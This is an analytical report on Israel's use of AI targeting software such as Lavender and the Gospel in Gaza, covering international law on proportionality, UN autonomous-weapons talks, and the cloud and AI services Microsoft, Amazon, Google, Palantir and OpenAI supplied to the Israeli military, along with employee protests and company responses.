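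Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file, and that in a large war this isn't always possible. He is right that a strike isn't illegal just because no lawyer reviewed it. But his reply weakens Mimran and Dahan's defence, which relies on lawyers catching what analysts miss. The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not separate the software's conclusions from people's, which weakens the defence further. Mimran told the Post that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but not, he thought, for quality.

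### One strike at a time

Proportionality applies to each attack separately. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that this makes legal review nearly useless once software supplies targets by the thousand, because every strike can pass even when total civilian deaths are enormous. A thousand strikes with ten expected civilian deaths each would kill 10,000 civilians, and the rule sets no cumulative limit. The IDF's own daily cap on the number of civilians put at risk lasted only two days.

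Other parts of the law, such as those on crimes against humanity and genocide, concern patterns of conduct rather than single strikes. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice is about the whole campaign. Even the rules for single strikes require commanders to learn from earlier ones, since a commander who discovers that his casualty estimates are always too low can't lawfully keep using them. He will discover this only if someone counts the dead, which officers said the IDF rarely did.

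The essay's claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI is weaker, because its own opening scene suggests otherwise. About two days into the war, according to an account in Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. A government willing to bomb without targets doesn't need software to find them, and air forces in the Second World War destroyed whole cities without such software.

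Ben Daniel makes a better argument about legal cover, which is that officers who would have refused an order to flatten a neighbourhood might have approved the same destruction one building at a time, with a file for each. This is plausible, but proving it would require testimony from the people who approved the strikes.

### Software faults and policy choices

Better software would have prevented only some of the deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the IDF bombs the homes of 100 men marked as fighters, that ten of the men are civilians, and that each strike also kills five relatives or neighbours. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 people. The other 450 would still die, because commanders had decided to attack junior fighters at home and to accept five civilian deaths each time.

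Mistaking slang for a threat is a software fault, but people chose to count police officers as operatives, lower the threshold and shorten the checks. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza resulted from human decisions, and Sylvia likewise blames targeting failures "solely on human choices". The software still affected those choices, because a policy of attacking every junior member of Hamas at home needs a way of finding tens of thousands of people.

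### Why the UN weapons talks may not cover Lavender

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require a machine to select and attack a target without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty against such weapons, accepts that the Gospel and Lavender are not among them, because a person decides on each strike separately. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) also put decision-support systems in a separate category and warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Under such definitions, a 20-second approval can be enough to keep software from counting as an autonomous weapon, however little the person contributes.

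The first official reactions to the Lavender report came within days. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told CNN on 4 April 2024 that the United States was looking at it. The next day UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled and that algorithms should have no part in life-and-death decisions affecting whole families. On 15 April UN experts deplored the "purported" use of AI to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites their statement.

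Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, met in Geneva that November. During the meeting, the Red Cross statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) urged them to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

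Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 both phrases were gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the outcome he reports matches the ABC News account.

The UN also holds informal exchanges on military AI in general, which are more relevant to the Israeli systems. For the June 2026 session, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raised the use of AI in deciding whom to target and how to weigh civilian harm.

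### The case in AI ethics and safety writing

Writers on AI ethics mostly use Lavender as a warning about human oversight. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares it with surveillance systems such as China's IJOP in Xinjiang and finds that letting operators defer to Lavender leaves little room to contest its output. The paper also treats the 10% error rate as a property of the system, although the rate would change with the threshold. An article in Just Security warns that people who defer to software for long enough may lose the expertise to challenge it, making their approval a formality.

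*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that policymakers debating AI safety have concentrated on whether advanced models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected militaries' existing use of AI for surveillance and targeting. Limits on the computing power used to train a model, a common proposal in that debate, would probably not have affected Lavender, because scoring 2.3 million people from phone and surveillance records does not require an especially large model.

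## Which technology companies supplied the Israeli military, and how did they respond to criticism?

During the war in Gaza, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir supplied the Israeli military, which also bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft. No public evidence shows that any of them built the Gospel or Lavender, but Israeli intelligence officers say they used data stored on Microsoft's and Amazon's servers when preparing some strikes.

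"Supplying AI to the military" can mean providing cloud computing, commercial AI services or targeting software. Cloud computing is rented storage and processing power, which a customer can use for payroll or for intercepted phone calls. Commercial AI services are ready-made tools that ordinary businesses also buy, such as transcription, translation and language models. Targeting software suggests or marks what to attack, and the IDF appears to have developed its own. A company can truthfully deny supplying targeting software even if an analyst chooses a target based on text its tool translated.

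### Amazon, Google and Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to Israeli government ministries. Both companies opened data centres in Israel, which makes it harder for foreign courts to reach the data. Google has said the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

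Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation from August 2024, describes wider military use. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the IDF's central computing unit, told a conference that the military's internal cloud had overloaded when the ground invasion began. The military turned to commercial providers for more capacity. Dembinsky called the internal cloud, which runs on the IDF's own servers, a "weapons platform", with applications for marking bombing targets. The IDF said it had not moved attack systems or classified information from its internal cloud to the companies' clouds.

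Three security sources said one of military intelligence's surveillance systems was on Amazon's servers. Sources called its operational value "negligible" compared with that of the internal systems, but three people who took part in attacks said it had provided "supplementary information" before a number of airstrikes, some of which killed many civilians. In another case, an officer used the system to check who was in a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding. The building was full of displaced and sick people, and the IDF called off the strike. These accounts link Amazon's storage to checks before particular strikes, but not to the software that suggested targets. The reporters could not confirm whether any outside company had helped develop Lavender, which they said the IDF later used less because it was not reliable enough.

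There is less evidence about Google. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, says The Washington Post found that Google Cloud employees had worked directly with the IDF to deliver AI tools, although Google had said it worked only with civilian agencies. Sylvia wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet reported exactly how the military used Google's tools. No public evidence connects Google's cloud services to the choice of a particular target.

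The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service. It also described a secret code for cases where a foreign court demanded Israeli data and barred the companies from disclosing the demand. They would alert Israel by paying it a sum that matched the foreign country's dialling code. In replies that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre republished, Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality obligations, and Google called the suggestion of illegal activity "absurd". Neither said whether it had used the code. The ban on suspension matters more for the military's access, because Google and Amazon may have given up the power to suspend service, which Microsoft later used.

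### Microsoft and OpenAI

The best usage figures come from an Associated Press investigation of internal company data, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The investigation found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. Much of the 200-fold rise is probably due to a low starting point, and none of these figures shows what soldiers did with the tools.

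An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. For example, Azure could find passages in which people gave each other directions, and the military's software could use these to pinpoint a location. This is the most direct public account of a commercial AI service contributing to target selection, though it comes from one anonymous officer. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the article does not link them to Microsoft's software. The IDF says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

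OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. About a year before the investigation, it had replaced its ban on military use with terms that allow some "national security use cases".

### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit.

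Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". That would be more than four calls a day for each of the about 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, including small children, so it was probably a target for capacity rather than a count of actual calls. By July 2025 the military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The reporters equated this to 200 million hours of audio but could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

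Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive.

Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The IDF denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's findings contradicted that denial within two months.

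### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept

Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company said it had not supplied the military with software for surveillance or operations, but acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers. This is a serious gap, because a Microsoft AI specialist had told veterans of the IDF's computing unit in 2022 that they could run the company's AI tools on servers disconnected from the internet. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the first review also cleared Microsoft because "those who knew most told the least".

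After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions for one unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith credited the newspaper's sources with information that the company could not get itself.

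In *Israel/OPT*, Davies and Abraham (2025) identified the unit as Unit 8200 and reported that it planned to move the data to Amazon. If it did, the data survived the cutoff.

The investigators read Microsoft's business records but not the stored data, because the company does not open customers' files in such reviews. They could establish that the military had bought storage and AI services, but not whether anyone had used recorded calls to choose targets.

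In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed the findings and promised an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and stricter checks before national security contracts. Microsoft still provides the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. The cutoff stopped specific subscriptions, but the ministry can still buy the kind of tool the intelligence officer described to the Associated Press.

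Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that headquarters had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open about the military's use of Microsoft's systems. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* adds that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

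Microsoft also faced legal risk in Europe because it had stored the data there. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 of foreign lawsuits. After the Guardian's report, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft's processing had "facilitated war crimes", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

The defence ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. It has already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

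### The Arabic language model and facial recognition

Unit 8200 also set out to build its own version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model offline, and existing models handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained a model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. A security source said that even a call asking a friend to come outside was "gold" for training.

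After 7 October the unit sought help from reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google said that its employees' reserve duty had nothing to do with the company. The Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of its staff had taken part during reserve duty. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the military had begun using it. The military was already using smaller language models in the West Bank, and sources said these had led to many more arrests there. Nobody has reported that the large model helped to select targets in Gaza.

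The commercial supplier is clearer for facial recognition in Gaza. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the military was using software from the Israeli company Corsight alongside Google Photos, a free consumer product. Officers had started the programme to look for hostages, then extended it to people with suspected ties to armed groups. Soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint after the system matched his face to a wanted list, and later released him. These reports concern identification and detention. The evidence that the military used facial recognition before strikes comes from the soldier who told The Washington Post that colleagues compared photographs with the Lavender database.

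### Palantir

Palantir, an American data analysis company, announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024 to support "war-related missions". According to The Decoder, the company has since said that Israel's targeting systems are independent of its technology and existed before the partnership. The IDF had used the Gospel since 2021, so that system did predate the partnership. But Palantir's statement does not cover what its own products do for the military. Sylvia notes that Palantir has publicised its support for Israeli surveillance and targeting, which is a closer connection to targeting than the cloud companies have acknowledged. No public evidence shows which targets, if any, its software helped to select.

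### Protests inside the companies

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon employees against Nimbus, grew after the war began. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people over a protest at its offices. In May nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end military contracts, and TIME reported that August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons and surveillance. Amazon responded to the August 2024 cloud investigation by saying that it wanted to make its technology available to "all our customers, wherever they are located", as quoted in Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* (2024). The digital rights group EFF says that Amazon did not acknowledge its later letter.

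Microsoft's employees had more success. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, interrupted Nadella's conference speech in May 2025. In August, protesters camped at headquarters and entered Smith's office, and Microsoft fired four employees over those protests. The leak probably had more influence than the protests, because Microsoft had reviewed employees' concerns in May and found nothing, then changed course after journalists published details it could check against its own records.

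Pressure on Microsoft for a full break has failed so far. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses, and EFF joined a call in May 2026 for it to publish its findings. The June summary is a few pages long and does not mention Haimovich. Protesters were still demanding a complete break that August, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that on 7 December a coalition of legal groups warned the company for the second time that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law.

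### Albanese's report and the export argument

In a July 2025 report, Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, accused companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Palantir of sustaining and profiting from an "economy of genocide", and asked prosecutors to investigate executives. Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "legally groundless" and defamatory. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff on an internal forum that using the word genocide for Gaza was deeply offensive to many Jewish people, and called the UN "transparently antisemitic".

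Neither reply addresses what the companies sold. In September of that year, Microsoft's findings supported the claim that cloud companies had provided important infrastructure. Criminal complicity is much harder to prove because it generally requires showing that executives knew how their services were contributing to crimes, and Microsoft denies that it knew about the surveillance.

In *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), the journalist Antony Loewenstein argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance on Palestinians and then exports them as proven in battle. Avi Dadon, the defence ministry's former head of purchasing, similarly called the IDF "a laboratory" for the American cloud companies and said that having it as a customer was one of their best selling points. The strongest objection is that Israel's largest category of arms exports in 2024 was missiles, rockets and air defence, much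 of which it developed to stop attacks from abroad, and that profiting from a war does not show that a government fought it to make sales.
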